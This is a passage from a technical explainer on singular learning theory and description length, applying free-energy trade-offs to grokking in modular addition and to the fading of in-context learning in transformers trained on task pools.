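Let S be a simple solution and C a complex one with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. As before, ΔL is the loss gap, and Δλ is now the difference between the coefficients. C has the lower free energy when

$$n\,\Delta L > \Delta\lambda\,\ln n, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n}{\ln n} > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

The ratio n/ln n rises without limit once n is above e, about 2.7, so it eventually exceeds any fixed Δλ/ΔL. This is because doubling the data doubles the accuracy advantage, nΔL, but adds only Δλ ln 2 to the difference in complexity penalty, regardless of the starting n.

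If Δλ is 50 and the loss gap is 0.001 nats, the crossover is where n/ln n = 50,000, at about 670,800 examples.

| Examples | Accuracy advantage of C (nats) | Extra complexity cost of C (nats) | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 345 | S, by 344 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 541 | S, by 491 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 656 | S, by 156 |
| 670,800 | 671 | 671 | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | C, by 309 |

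With a fixed complexity cost, the simple strategy's lead shrinks from the first example, but with a logarithmic cost it grows until n reaches 50,000 and then shrinks. Each new example adds about λ/n to the cost λ ln n. This increase is the loss that a Bayesian learner still incurs because the data have not yet fully determined its weights. At 50,000 examples, the increase is 50/50,000 = 0.001 nats larger for C than for the simple strategy, which exactly equals the loss gap, so each later example favours C.

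The crossover is also slightly more sensitive to the loss gap than with fixed costs. Halving the gap to 0.0005 nats slightly more than doubles the crossover, to about 1.42 million examples.

Dividing the free energy by n gives L + λ(ln n)/n, and (ln n)/n falls steadily from n = 3 onwards. The exchange argument for fixed costs therefore still applies, with λ in place of K. As the data grow, the solution with the lowest free energy can be replaced only by one whose complexity coefficient λ is the same or higher.

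### Equal losses

If two solutions have the same loss, the terms proportional to n cancel and the simpler one leads by Δλ ln n. With Δλ at 50, the lead is 345 nats after 1,000 examples and 691 after a million, and it grows without limit. If the complexity cost were fixed, the lead would be the same at every dataset size. The odds in favour of the simpler solution grow in proportion to $n^{\Delta\lambda}$.

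This growth is reliable only if the two solutions also make the same predictions. Otherwise, the chance difference between their total losses grows in proportion to √n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of ln n. Yang and Zhu's equally wrong theories about a fair coin are an example. Watanabe's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that all settings with the lowest loss make identical predictions.

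Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply the equal-loss comparison to grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They identify the rule as the solution with the lower coefficient, so it should have more posterior probability late in a run, when the rule and the stored answers both have almost no training loss. They warn against treating the amount of data as training time, since n stays fixed during the run. Carroll and colleagues note that these two terms cannot explain a change to a less complex solution as n grows, although the formula's smaller terms could allow one.

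### A solution that is better on both counts

When one solution has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, both terms favour it and there is no crossover. Carroll and colleagues expect this in the regression task when the pool contains very few tasks. The memorizing strategy is then probably simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it. This fits Panwar and colleagues' runs with the smallest pools.

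A larger pool gives the memorizing strategy more to store, which raises Δλ, and reduces its advantage in accuracy, which lowers ΔL. Carroll and colleagues therefore predict that ridge regression comes first and the memorizing strategy replaces it later. Each increase in the pool delays this crossover. With a large enough pool, the crossover would come after the end of training, and the network would appear to have settled on ridge regression permanently.

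### Small samples and neglected terms

Watanabe's formula is an approximation for large n, and the terms its short version omits can matter a great deal on small datasets. *DSLT 2* gives an example with a single weight and two solutions. The simpler solution has a λ of 1/4 and the other has a λ of 1/2, but the simpler one's loss is 0.1 higher. Numerical integration shows that the simpler one wins until n is about 17, whereas the short formula implies that the more accurate one always wins, because 0.1n is larger than ¼ ln n for every n. The difference comes from constants that the short formula omits, such as how steeply the loss rises around each solution.

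Including a constant, Δc, changes the condition for a crossover to

$$n\,\Delta L = \Delta\lambda\,\ln n + \Delta c$$

so a fixed cost and a logarithmic one can operate together. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this equation in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network squeezes six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. One solution represents five of the inputs, and its weights form a pentagon when drawn as arrows on a plane. Another represents all six and forms a hexagon. The hexagon lowers the loss from 0.0687 to 0.0482, but it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free. Each of these adds 1/2 to the coefficient, which rises from 7 to 8.5. The hexagon's weights are also larger, and the prior penalizes them by a further 2.75 nats.

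With these values, the equation predicts a crossover at 601 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. Without the 2.75 nats from the prior, the predicted crossover would have been about 445. The agreement is impressive, but this is a tiny network for which the researchers could calculate both coefficients exactly.

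The constant matters less on large datasets unless it is also large. In the example with Δλ = 50, adding 100 nats to the complex solution's cost would move the crossover from about 670,800 to 778,000 examples. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes that BIC and similar approximations differ from the true free energy by an amount of constant order. This error therefore becomes small relative to the total as the data grow, but it does not disappear.

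The theorem also requires independent examples and a loss that varies smoothly with the weights. Another condition limits how much the difference in loss between any setting of the weights and the best setting can vary across examples. This condition holds automatically if some setting exactly reproduces the process that generated the data, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

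The formula describes an exact Bayesian posterior over all settings of the weights. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent, which produces one setting at a time, follows that posterior. The crossover calculation also assumes that each solution and its coefficient stay the same as n grows. That is reasonable for a rule or a fixed pool of tasks, but a table of training answers needs a new entry for every new example.

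## Theory: why memorizing costs more as the dataset grows

A rule stays the same length however many questions it covers, but a lookup table gets longer with every answer the learner adds. Because the table grows, it is not directly covered by the theorem that the best strategy's complexity never falls as data grow.

### A lookup table for addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap round after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and their main training set contained 30% of these, or about 3,830.

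Every answer is one of 113 numbers. Without a rule that links answers to questions, stating one answer takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.82$ bits, so a table of n answers takes 6.82n bits. The questions add no bits because the receiver already has them. Song and Ye (2026) use the same count for modular arithmetic in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. Their networks could output two extra symbols, which raises the figure to 6.85 bits per answer.

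The rule has the same cost at every dataset size. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights which rule their network had learned. It treats each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face with 113 hours. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b leads to the angle for their sum, and a full turn takes care of the modulus. For each possible answer c, the network computes

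$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which is largest when c is correct. The network adds up these values for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which makes the correct answer stand out from its neighbours. Nothing in this calculation refers to a particular training example.

The number of bits that such a rule takes up in a network is hard to determine. Suppose it is 5,000.

| Training examples | Stored answers (bits) | Rule (bits) | Shorter description |
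|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 682 | 5,000 | stored answers, by 4,318 |
| 733 | 4,999 | 5,000 | about equal |
| 3,830 | 26,121 | 5,000 | rule, by 21,121 |
| 12,769 | 87,087 | 5,000 | rule, by 82,087 |

The crossover is at 5,000/6.82, or about 733 examples, which is less than 6% of the full table.

This result depends heavily on the assumed length of the rule. In Python, the expression `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, or 72 bits, and would be shorter than the table once the table held 11 examples. If the rule took 50,000 bits, it would become shorter than the table at about 7,330 examples, or 57% of the full table. If it took more than 87,087 bits, it would be longer than even the full table.

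Whether a rule can take fewer bits than memorizing also depends on the modulus. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, contrasts the p² entries of an addition table modulo p with the single operation that generates them. Modulo 7, the full table takes only 138 bits, so memorizing it always takes fewer bits than a 5,000-bit rule. The smallest prime modulus for which the full table takes more than 5,000 bits is 37.

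Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorizing half the table for division modulo 113 would take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that got nearly all the training and test equations right had slightly fewer. Training can therefore find something more compact than the raw answers. This doesn't show how much more compact, because a smaller network might have room for the division rule and still fail to learn it.

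### Counting the same bits in two places

Memorized answers can count as part of the model or as part of the data. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as corrections to the model's predictions.

A strategy that gives all 113 possible answers the same probability takes almost no bits to state, but correcting it takes 6.82 bits per answer. A strategy that stores the answers needs no corrections, but its table takes 6.82 bits per answer. Storing only half the answers puts half the bits in the model and half in the corrections. For n answers, the total is 6.82n bits in all three cases. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) also notes that moving bits from the data to the model leaves the total length unchanged, so the model has achieved no compression.

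*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines pure memorization as the limiting case in which the model's length grows with the dataset rather than with the complexity of the patterns behind the data. Freeborn adds that compression is a matter of degree. For example, a table that uses a + b = b + a needs only one entry for each mirrored pair. If the training set is a random 30% of the full table, this reduces the number of entries from about 3,830 to 3,260 and saves roughly 3,900 bits, but the table still has to store most of the answers.

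If we count the bits as corrections, the formula for fixed complexities still applies. Guessing has a complexity close to zero and a loss of 6.82 bits per example. The rule has a complexity of 5,000 bits and a loss of zero, so the crossover is again at about 733 examples. Each example multiplies the posterior odds of the rule over guessing by 113, so about 733 examples cancel prior odds of $2^{5000}$ to 1 against the rule.

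### The rule starts as the more complex option

With 100 examples, the stored answers take 682 bits and the general rule takes 5,000, so memorizing is the simpler solution and a learner with a simplicity prior should choose it. Marty and colleagues likewise note that a preference for short descriptions can lead to memorizing a few training points when data are scarce.

Whether complexity rises or falls in grokking depends on which models are compared. At 3,830 examples, replacing the stored answers with the rule shrinks the model from about 26,000 bits to 5,000. But the best model for 100 examples is a table of answers that takes only 682 bits, while the best model for 3,830 is the 5,000-bit rule. The rule's success on the larger dataset is therefore another case of a more complex solution winning as data grow, even though the rule is simpler than the table it replaces.

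Nanda and colleagues argue, in an appendix they label as speculation, that the complexity of memorizing grows with the training set while the complexity of generalizing is constant, so "The two must cross at some point!" This holds only if there are enough possible examples, as the tables for small moduli show.

### Costs measured by the size of the weights

Complexity can also be measured by the size of a solution's weights instead of in bits. Many experiments on grokking use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect that memorizing a larger dataset takes larger weights to answer with the same confidence.

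Suppose a network has learned the solution with the lowest complexity penalty that fits its training set, and researchers then add one example. If the network already predicts the new answer, its solution and penalty can stay the same. This is true of a general rule for every example it covers. If the network gets the new answer wrong, its solution has to change. The new solution should not have a lower penalty than the old one, because it would also fit the smaller set, and training would have found it first. A memorizing network has to change for nearly every new example, so its penalty should rise as the dataset grows. Varma and colleagues use "critical dataset size" for the point where the memorizing and general solutions have the same penalty.

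*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (2026) proves a related result about Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and column, as in a modular addition table. The paper constructs a network with small weights that computes the whole addition table. It then proves that no network with weights below a certain size can fit a random selection of entries and still be confidently wrong on a fixed share of the table, with a probability that approaches 1 as the table grows.

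The proof is a counting argument. For any one set of wrong entries that covers a fixed share of a table with N entries, the chance that a random training set almost entirely misses it is at most $e^{-cN}$, where c is a positive constant. Low-complexity networks can produce only a limited number of such sets, and that number grows more slowly than $e^{cN}$. The chance that even one low-complexity but wrong network fits the training set therefore shrinks to zero as N grows. The theorem describes which networks exist and does not show that training will find the correct one.

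### A fixed pool of tasks

In the regression task, the pool of M tasks is fixed, so the millionth training sequence adds no new task to store. The memorizing strategy still predicts that sequence slightly better than ridge regression does.

The calculation is easy for a pool of biased coins in which each coin's probability of heads is a random number between 0 and 1. Each training sequence consists of ten tosses of one coin from the pool, and the learner predicts each toss from the earlier ones. Wurgaft and colleagues train transformers on a similar task, with urns of coloured balls instead of coins.

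The generalizing strategy ignores the pool. After h heads in t tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is the best prediction for a coin that could have any bias. The memorizing strategy stores the bias of every coin in the pool and gives more weight to the coins that fit the tosses so far.

With a pool of 100 coins, the memorizing strategy saves about 0.0142 bits per sequence on average. If each stored bias takes 10 bits, storing the pool takes 1,000 bits. Ignoring the short program each strategy also needs, the memorizing strategy has the shorter description after about 70,000 sequences.

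| Coins in the pool | Storage cost (bits) | Saving per sequence (bits) | Crossover (sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0142 | 70,000 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.0071 | 281,000 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 0.0036 | 1,124,000 |

Doubling the pool doubles the storage needed to memorize it and halves the resulting reduction in loss, so the crossover comes four times as late. The reduction halves because the pool is a random sample of all possible coins. The typical difference between a sample of M coins and the whole population is proportional to 1/√M, and the reduction in loss is proportional to the square of that difference.

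The number of bits needed for storage still rises slightly, because more data justify more precision. Ten times as many sequences would add about 1.7 bits per coin, or 17%, while the total saving would grow tenfold.

In the regression task, most of the memorizing strategy's advantage should come early in each sequence. Carroll and colleagues note that its predictions differ most from those of ridge regression when the context holds few pairs, especially when there are no more pairs than coefficients to estimate. With enough pairs, both strategies can identify the task.

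Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each strategy's complexity by compressing its code together with any data it needs. For the memorizing strategy, that data includes the full table of tasks, so the strategy's complexity rises with task diversity.

The same reasoning applies to images. Marty and colleagues designed a task in which a network must tell whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. Each image also carries a small watermark from a fixed bank of random patterns, which gives a clue to the answer. To use the clue, the network has to memorize the bank. The complexity penalty for doing so depends on the number of patterns, while the benefit grows with every image, so their theory predicts that a network won't use the watermarks until it has enough training images.

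### How one trade-off gives opposite results

Let a memorizing strategy store J items at s bits each, and let $K_G$ be the complexity of the general rule. If memorizing lowers the loss by ΔL bits per example, then after n examples the rule's description is longer than the memorizing strategy's by

$$K_G - sJ + n\,\Delta L$$

Memorizing wins when this is positive, and the rule wins when it is negative.

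In modular addition, every training example is a new item to store, so J = n. Both strategies can fit the training answers, so ΔL is zero. The expression becomes $K_G - sn$, which is positive on small datasets, where stored answers win, and negative once $n$ exceeds $K_G/s$, where the rule wins.

In the tasks with a fixed pool, J stays at M, so the expression is $K_G - sM + n\,\Delta L$. If the pool takes more space to store than the rule, the expression is negative for small $n$ and turns positive at $n = (sM-K_G)/\Delta L$, so the rule wins until that point and the stored tasks win after it.

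| | Grokking in modular addition | Fading in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the memorizing strategy stores | the answer to each training example | a fixed pool of tasks |
| What grows with the data | the number of stored answers | the total saving in loss |
| Costlier strategy with little data | the rule | the stored pool, unless it is very small |
| Costlier strategy with much data | the stored answers | the stored pool, unless it is very small |
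| Winner with little data | the stored answers | the rule |
| Winner with much data | the rule | the stored pool |

"Costlier" here refers to the complexity of the strategy alone, without the loss.

English plurals include both cases. A learner who memorized "cats", "dogs" and "tables" separately would need another entry for every regular noun, while the rule "add -s" covers them all. Irregular nouns form a limited list, and the common ones recur, so with enough data the gain from storing them outweighs the added complexity.

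The important difference is whether the stored items come up again in new data. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random pairs at every step. There are ten billion pairs, so the network almost never saw the same one twice, and a stored sum would rarely have been useful. Training loss and test loss fell together, without grokking. When the researchers limited training to the same 700 examples, grokking occurred. In the regression task, the inputs are also new at every step, but the tasks recur, so storing the tasks still helps.

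Varma and colleagues suggest that the larger weights needed to memorize more data also explain why a penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Copying a label from the row is a general method, so with enough data it should need smaller weights than storing the labels.

### More data and more training

The trade-off depends on the amount of data, which stays fixed during a grokking run. A 5,000-bit rule is about 21,000 bits shorter than a list of the answers to 3,830 examples, and this is already true at the first training step. Nanda and colleagues' networks nevertheless memorized the training set first and needed around 10,000 passes through it to generalize.

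The trade-off alone does not explain this delay, so Varma and colleagues also assume that networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorize. A rule with a short description can still be slow to learn. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. The rule takes one line to state, but in some settings networks that generalized from smaller datasets failed to learn from a larger one in the time allowed.

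## Training experiments on fading in-context learning

If fading in-context learning comes from a trade-off between loss and complexity, when a network starts relying on its stored tasks should depend predictably on the size of the task pool. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on three kinds of task. For each combination of settings, they trained 11 networks, usually for 100,000 steps, and doubled the pool size from one network to the next, from 4 tasks to 4,096.

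### Three tasks, each with two strategies

The urn task works like the pool of biased coins, but with more than two outcomes. Each urn holds balls of several colours in its own proportions. A training sequence consists of draws with replacement from one urn in the pool. The generalizing strategy adds one to each colour's count so far and predicts from the resulting counts, while the memorizing strategy stores the proportions of every urn.

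The regression task is the one that Raventós and colleagues used, with the same two strategies.

The classification task is a simplified version of the handwriting task. Each item is a list of random numbers with a label, 0 or 1. Each sequence shows noisy copies of items from the pool with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of those items without its label. The generalizing strategy is to find close matches to the last item in the sequence and copy their labels. The memorizing strategy is to ignore the rest of the sequence and compare the last item with every item in the pool.

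Both strategies have exact formulas in all three tasks, so the researchers could calculate what each would predict for any sequence and compare this with the network's output. Let d be the average difference between two sets of predictions, and let h be the network. Their measure, the relative distance, is

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{r+1}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{d(h,f_{\text{gen}})-d(h,f_{\text{mem}})}{d(f_{\text{gen}},f_{\text{mem}})}$$

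The relative distance is 0 for a network that exactly matches the generalizing strategy and 1 for one that exactly matches the memorizing strategy. If the two strategies are 0.04 apart and the network is 0.03 from the generalizing one and 0.01 from the memorizing one, the relative distance is 0.75.

A network that resembles neither strategy can also score 0.5 if it is equally far from both, so the researchers also reported its distance from each strategy. They left out the earliest part of training, when no blend of the two strategies comes close to the network's output.

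Networks with small pools turned to the memorizing strategy almost immediately. With medium pools, they first approached the generalizing strategy and later moved to the memorizing one. With large pools, they often stayed near the generalizing strategy until training ended. In classification, the shift toward the generalizing strategy and then away from it often appeared at only one or two pool sizes.

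Fading also occurred in the urn task, where the single-layer transformers never learned an induction head (a circuit that finds an earlier match in the input and copies what followed it). The decline of induction heads therefore can't explain every case of fading.

### A formula with three fitted numbers

The crossover formula of Wurgaft and colleagues comes from an expression for the log odds of the memorizing strategy after N training steps with a pool of M tasks:

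$$\eta(N,M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

The first term is the evidence, and ΔL(M) is the loss gap, which the researchers calculated from the two strategies' predictions. To estimate how much less efficiently a network learns than an ideal Bayesian learner, they assumed that the network's loss after n steps exceeds its final level by $A/n^{\alpha}$, where A is a constant. They summed this excess over N steps and divided by the strategy's loss, which gives an effective number of examples proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. If α is 1/2, a million steps provide only ten times as much evidence as 10,000 steps.

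This step is a heuristic. In the derivation, γ includes the strategy's loss, which changes with pool size, but the fit uses the same γ for all 11 networks.

The second term is the complexity penalty, and the factor ln 2 converts it from bits to nats. The exponent β allows a transformer to penalize complexity less than the simplicity prior $2^{-K}$ does. Suppose the memorizing strategy takes 10,000 bits and the generalizing one 2,000. With β = 1 the difference is 8,000 bits, but with β = 1/2 it is 100 − 44.7, or about 55.

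The researchers estimated K by compression. They wrote each strategy as a short Python program without comments or unnecessary spaces, added its stored data, and compressed the result with four standard programs. They used the size of the smallest file as the estimate. This is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed exactly. They acknowledge that the estimate also ignores that some operations may be easier for a transformer than others.

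The log odds then determine how much weight each strategy gets in the predicted output:

$$h_{\text{pred}} = p\,f_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,f_{\text{gen}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

When η is 0, the prediction lies halfway between the two strategies. When η is 3, the memorizing strategy has 95% of the weight.

Wurgaft and colleagues chose α, β and γ to make this blend match the outputs of the trained networks. For each grid of pool sizes and training steps, they fitted the three numbers to 80% of the points and tested the fit on the rest. They did this for 72 grids, which differed in context length, the number of colours or coefficients, and network width.

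| Task | Match with the network's predictions (mean) | Correlation with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

R² is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the formula explains. A rank correlation measures how well the formula puts values in the right order. The last column compares p, the formula's weight on the memorizing strategy, with the measured relative distance.

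### How much the fit can show

Three numbers describe a whole map well. An earlier method fits the blend separately at every point, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of these maps, and it cannot predict the blend at points it has not fitted. All three numbers are necessary. Without β, the formula penalizes complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicts that the networks memorize too soon.

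However, the test was easier than it might appear from the scores. The held-back points came from the same grid as the others, so the formula mostly had to fill gaps rather than extrapolate to larger pools or longer training. Where the two strategies nearly agree, almost any blend of them will match a network that has learned either one. The correlations with relative distance are more informative, because the researchers did not fit the formula to that measure. But fitting the blend to the networks' outputs already places each network somewhere between the same two strategies.

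In three classification maps, the compressed programs for the two strategies were about the same size when the pool was small, so the formula predicted less memorization than the networks showed. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the size of the generalizing program by five. The adjustment is reasonable if matching items within a sequence is harder for a transformer than the program's length implies, but it amounts to a fourth fitted number, and they chose it after seeing the result.

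A good fit also doesn't show that complexity causes the delay. Within a map, the complexity term changes only with the pool size M, so anything else that grows as a power of M, such as the time a network needs to learn the pool, could replace it with different fitted numbers. The compressed file sizes also aren't measured from the networks, whereas Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity from trained weights.

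The researchers chose the two strategies before fitting, so the formula can't reveal a third. Turnbull and Simon regard ridge regression as an unfinished version of the memorizing strategy. If they are right, a network gradually completing a single solution could also look like a shifting blend of two. The formula also covers only the period after a network has come close to the two strategies, so it can't explain how the network learned to generalize.

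### Predictions about the course of training

The formula predicts that the weight on the memorizing strategy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such curves fitted the relative distance closely in the urn task, but they let the starting point, steepness and final level vary between curves. The formula requires a final level of 1, which means complete memorization, but many networks did not reach it.

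They suspected the constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Lowering it gradually brought some networks much closer to the predicted curve, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when training began with 500 steps of rising learning rate but failed with 5,000, and longer training could bring back the early halt. The networks therefore follow the Bayesian prediction only under some training settings, and the formula has no term for those settings.

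A second prediction is that a small change in pool size or training time has a large effect on behaviour near the crossover. The maps show a narrow boundary between the two strategies. The researchers measured its sharpness from the S-shaped curves they had already fitted, so that measurement is not a separate test of the formula.

The most distinctive prediction concerns how long in-context learning lasts. For large pools, the memorizing strategy's complexity is roughly proportional to M. If the loss gap is also roughly proportional to 1/M, as it was for the pools of coins, the crossover formula gives

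$$N^* \propto M^{(1+\beta)/(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is above 1 whenever β is positive, so the time to fading should grow faster than the pool. With α = 0 and β = 1 the exponent is 2, and doubling the pool makes the crossover four times as late, as in the coin example. With α = β = 1/2 the exponent is 3, and doubling the pool makes it eight times as late.

To test this, the researchers lowered the learning rate gradually and trained some urn networks for much longer, with 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The time to the crossover grew faster than linearly, and most of the measured times agreed well with the formula. The last two crossovers came later than predicted because the networks moved more slowly towards memorizing. The researchers suggest that the benefit of lowering the learning rate diminishes during long runs. The result supports growth at least as steep as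 the formula predicts, but the formula's errors occur at the large pools, which matter most for extrapolating beyond the tested range.

Networks memorized more when the researchers widened the layers that process each position separately. The boundary moved towards larger pools, and the fitted β fell roughly exponentially with width. The researchers infer that larger models may penalize complexity less. This is plausible because a wider network can store a larger table of tasks, but β is fitted, so it would also reflect other effects of width, such as faster learning.

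### Whether every finite pool leads to memorizing

For any finite pool, the memorizing strategy has the lower expected loss, so the formula always gives a finite crossover. Two years earlier, however, Raventós and colleagues had found a threshold of task diversity above which more training made their networks more like ridge regression.

They varied the amount of data while keeping the pool of tasks fixed. Their main eight-layer network trained for 500,000 steps with 256, 512 or 1,024 sequences per step. More data moved its predictions away from ridge regression with pools of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it with pools of 32,768 or more. Doubling the number of steps instead of the sequences per step gave the same threshold. Even with the smallest amount of data, a network with 32,768 tasks trained on each about 3,900 times.

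A smaller network with four layers had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. To check whether it needed more training, they extended its runs to 2 million steps of 512 sequences, or about 250,000 sequences per task for a pool of 4,096. The threshold did not change. Above it, the networks' learning curves closely resembled those of a network that received new tasks throughout training.

They also recorded the step at which each small network came closest to ridge regression before moving away from it. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, this step was proportional to $M^{0.47}$. If that trend had continued, a network with 4,096 tasks would have reached its closest point in slightly less than twice as many steps as one with 1,024. Instead, the networks with more than 1,024 tasks kept approaching ridge regression until the end of the run. This break is hard to explain if the same slow process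 operates at every pool size. The closest approach comes before the crossover, so its growth does not directly contradict the steeper growth that Wurgaft and colleagues measured.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split by mathematically analyzing how a simplified learner trains. The training loss falls at every level of task diversity, but the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls throughout with 100.

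Wurgaft and colleagues present their reply as a refutation, arguing that Raventós and colleagues looked only at the distance to ridge regression. That distance can shrink while a network approaches the memorizing strategy even faster. In Wurgaft and colleagues' own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks came closer to both strategies over 100,000 steps, and the relative distance rose towards the memorizing one. They expect all of their networks to eventually turn away from ridge regression, though perhaps only after very long training.

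A numerical example shows how both observations can be correct. Suppose the two strategies are 0.04 apart, and a network is 0.100 from ridge regression and 0.132 from the memorizing strategy, so its relative distance is 0.10. Later it is 0.014 from ridge regression and 0.030 from the memorizing strategy. It is now much closer to ridge regression, but its relative distance has risen to 0.30.

The reply shows that a network could still memorize later even if its distance to ridge regression is shrinking, but not that it will. The relative distance could rise over 100,000 steps and still level off below 0.5, and the researchers' own networks often levelled off earlier than the formula predicts. The pools of 256 and 512 tasks are also well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues reported, although thresholds can differ between networks.

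Too little training could still explain the threshold. Raventós and colleagues lowered the learning rate during the second half of each run, so the last steps changed the weights very little, and they note this as a caveat. If the wait grows as the square or cube of the pool's size, a run four times as long reaches pools only 2 or about 1.6 times as large.

Limited capacity is another explanation. Each layer in these networks has about 12d² weights, where d is the number of values it uses to represent each position, so the main network has about 1.6 million weights and the small one about 200,000. The main network is eight times as large, and its threshold is also eight times as high. At the upper ends of the two threshold ranges, both networks have about six weights for each coefficient in the pool. At Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per weight, a network could store less than 5 bits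 per coefficient, even if it used all its weights for storage.

Two results from Raventós and colleagues do not fit a simple storage limit. First, raising d increased the threshold of the small network but not that of the main one. Second, a network that could store the pool only imprecisely should behave like a blurred version of the memorizing strategy, but the trained network did better on new tasks than such a version, even with the amount of blur that worked best on those tasks.

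The strongest evidence for a capacity limit comes from Gibson, Cui and Reddy's *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated by one of a pool of Markov chains, processes in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it. The generalizing strategy is to count which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and the memorizing strategy is to work out which stored chain produced the sequence.

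Gibson and colleagues found one threshold at about 94 chains and inferred another at about 7,000. Below the first, the networks memorized without ever finding the best generalizing strategy, which the researchers attribute to the speeds at which the two strategies develop. Between the thresholds, the networks generalized first and memorized later. Above the second, the researchers expect generalization to last indefinitely.

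No finite training run can confirm that expectation directly. They instead measured how long it took from the start of generalizing until the training loss fell below the best that any generalizing strategy can reach. For a pool of K chains, this time grew roughly as

$$(7000-K)^{-2}$$

which becomes infinite at 7,000 chains. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, gives a finite time for every pool. The two kinds of growth are hard to distinguish until the pool is close to the limit. Between 1,000 and 6,000 chains, this expression makes the wait 36 times as long, and so does a wait proportional to the square of the pool. At 6,900 chains, the two factors are 3,600 and 48.

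A separate estimate gave a similar limit. The share of chains that the networks would eventually memorize fell as the pool grew, and a straight line through the measurements reached zero at about 5,000 chains. A network that could not memorize the whole pool could still lower its loss by memorizing part of it, so a capacity limit can make generalization permanent only if partial memorization also stops being worthwhile.

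To find the source of the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that summarizes the sequence in a short list of numbers, then converts the summary into a prediction. Lengthening the summary raised the limit roughly exponentially, up to a point. Removing one layer from the part that makes the prediction lowered the limit by a factor of ten, while changing the part that reads the sequence made little difference. The network's main difficulty was apparently in retrieving the chain's probabilities rather than in recognizing the chain.

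A complexity penalty that recurs with every example could also produce a permanent threshold. A larger pool raises ΔK and lowers ΔL, so ridge regression would then win for good beyond some pool size. This fits the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, where stronger weight decay consistently lowered the threshold over a thousandfold range of strengths. They also found a threshold without weight decay, and suggest that training itself contains a hidden penalty of this kind.

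The theorem behind the formula therefore still holds, but it applies to a learner that can represent both strategies and whose complexity penalty is applied only once. Real networks may fail either condition. The results of Gibson and colleagues suggest that a true limit is more likely than Wurgaft and colleagues allow, at least for small transformers, though this conclusion is extrapolated from pools below the limit.

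### The trade-off within one prompt

The fitted formula gives a network one blend of strategies at each stage of training, whatever the prompt, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it only to sequences from the training pool. A network's strategy may instead depend on the prompt. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both strategies in a single network. It behaved like the memorizing strategy on sequences from its training tasks, but on new tasks it could often rely on statistics of the sequence itself, using a nearly separate part of its internal representation. This second ability emerged only when task diversity was high enough. A network that looks fully specialized on its training pool may therefore still generalize to new tasks.

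The trade-off between fit and complexity can also occur while a network reads a prompt, where the examples in the prompt are the data. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of simple (order-1) and complex (order-3) Markov chains. In an order-1 chain, the next symbol depends only on the previous one, and in an order-3 chain it depends on the previous three. Every order-1 chain is also a special case of an order-3 chain, so an order-3 chain can always fit a prompt generated by an order-1 chain.

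For a prompt of T symbols from an alphabet of V symbols, the Bayesian information criterion gives an order-s chain a complexity cost of

$$\frac{V^{s}(V-1)}{2}\ln T$$

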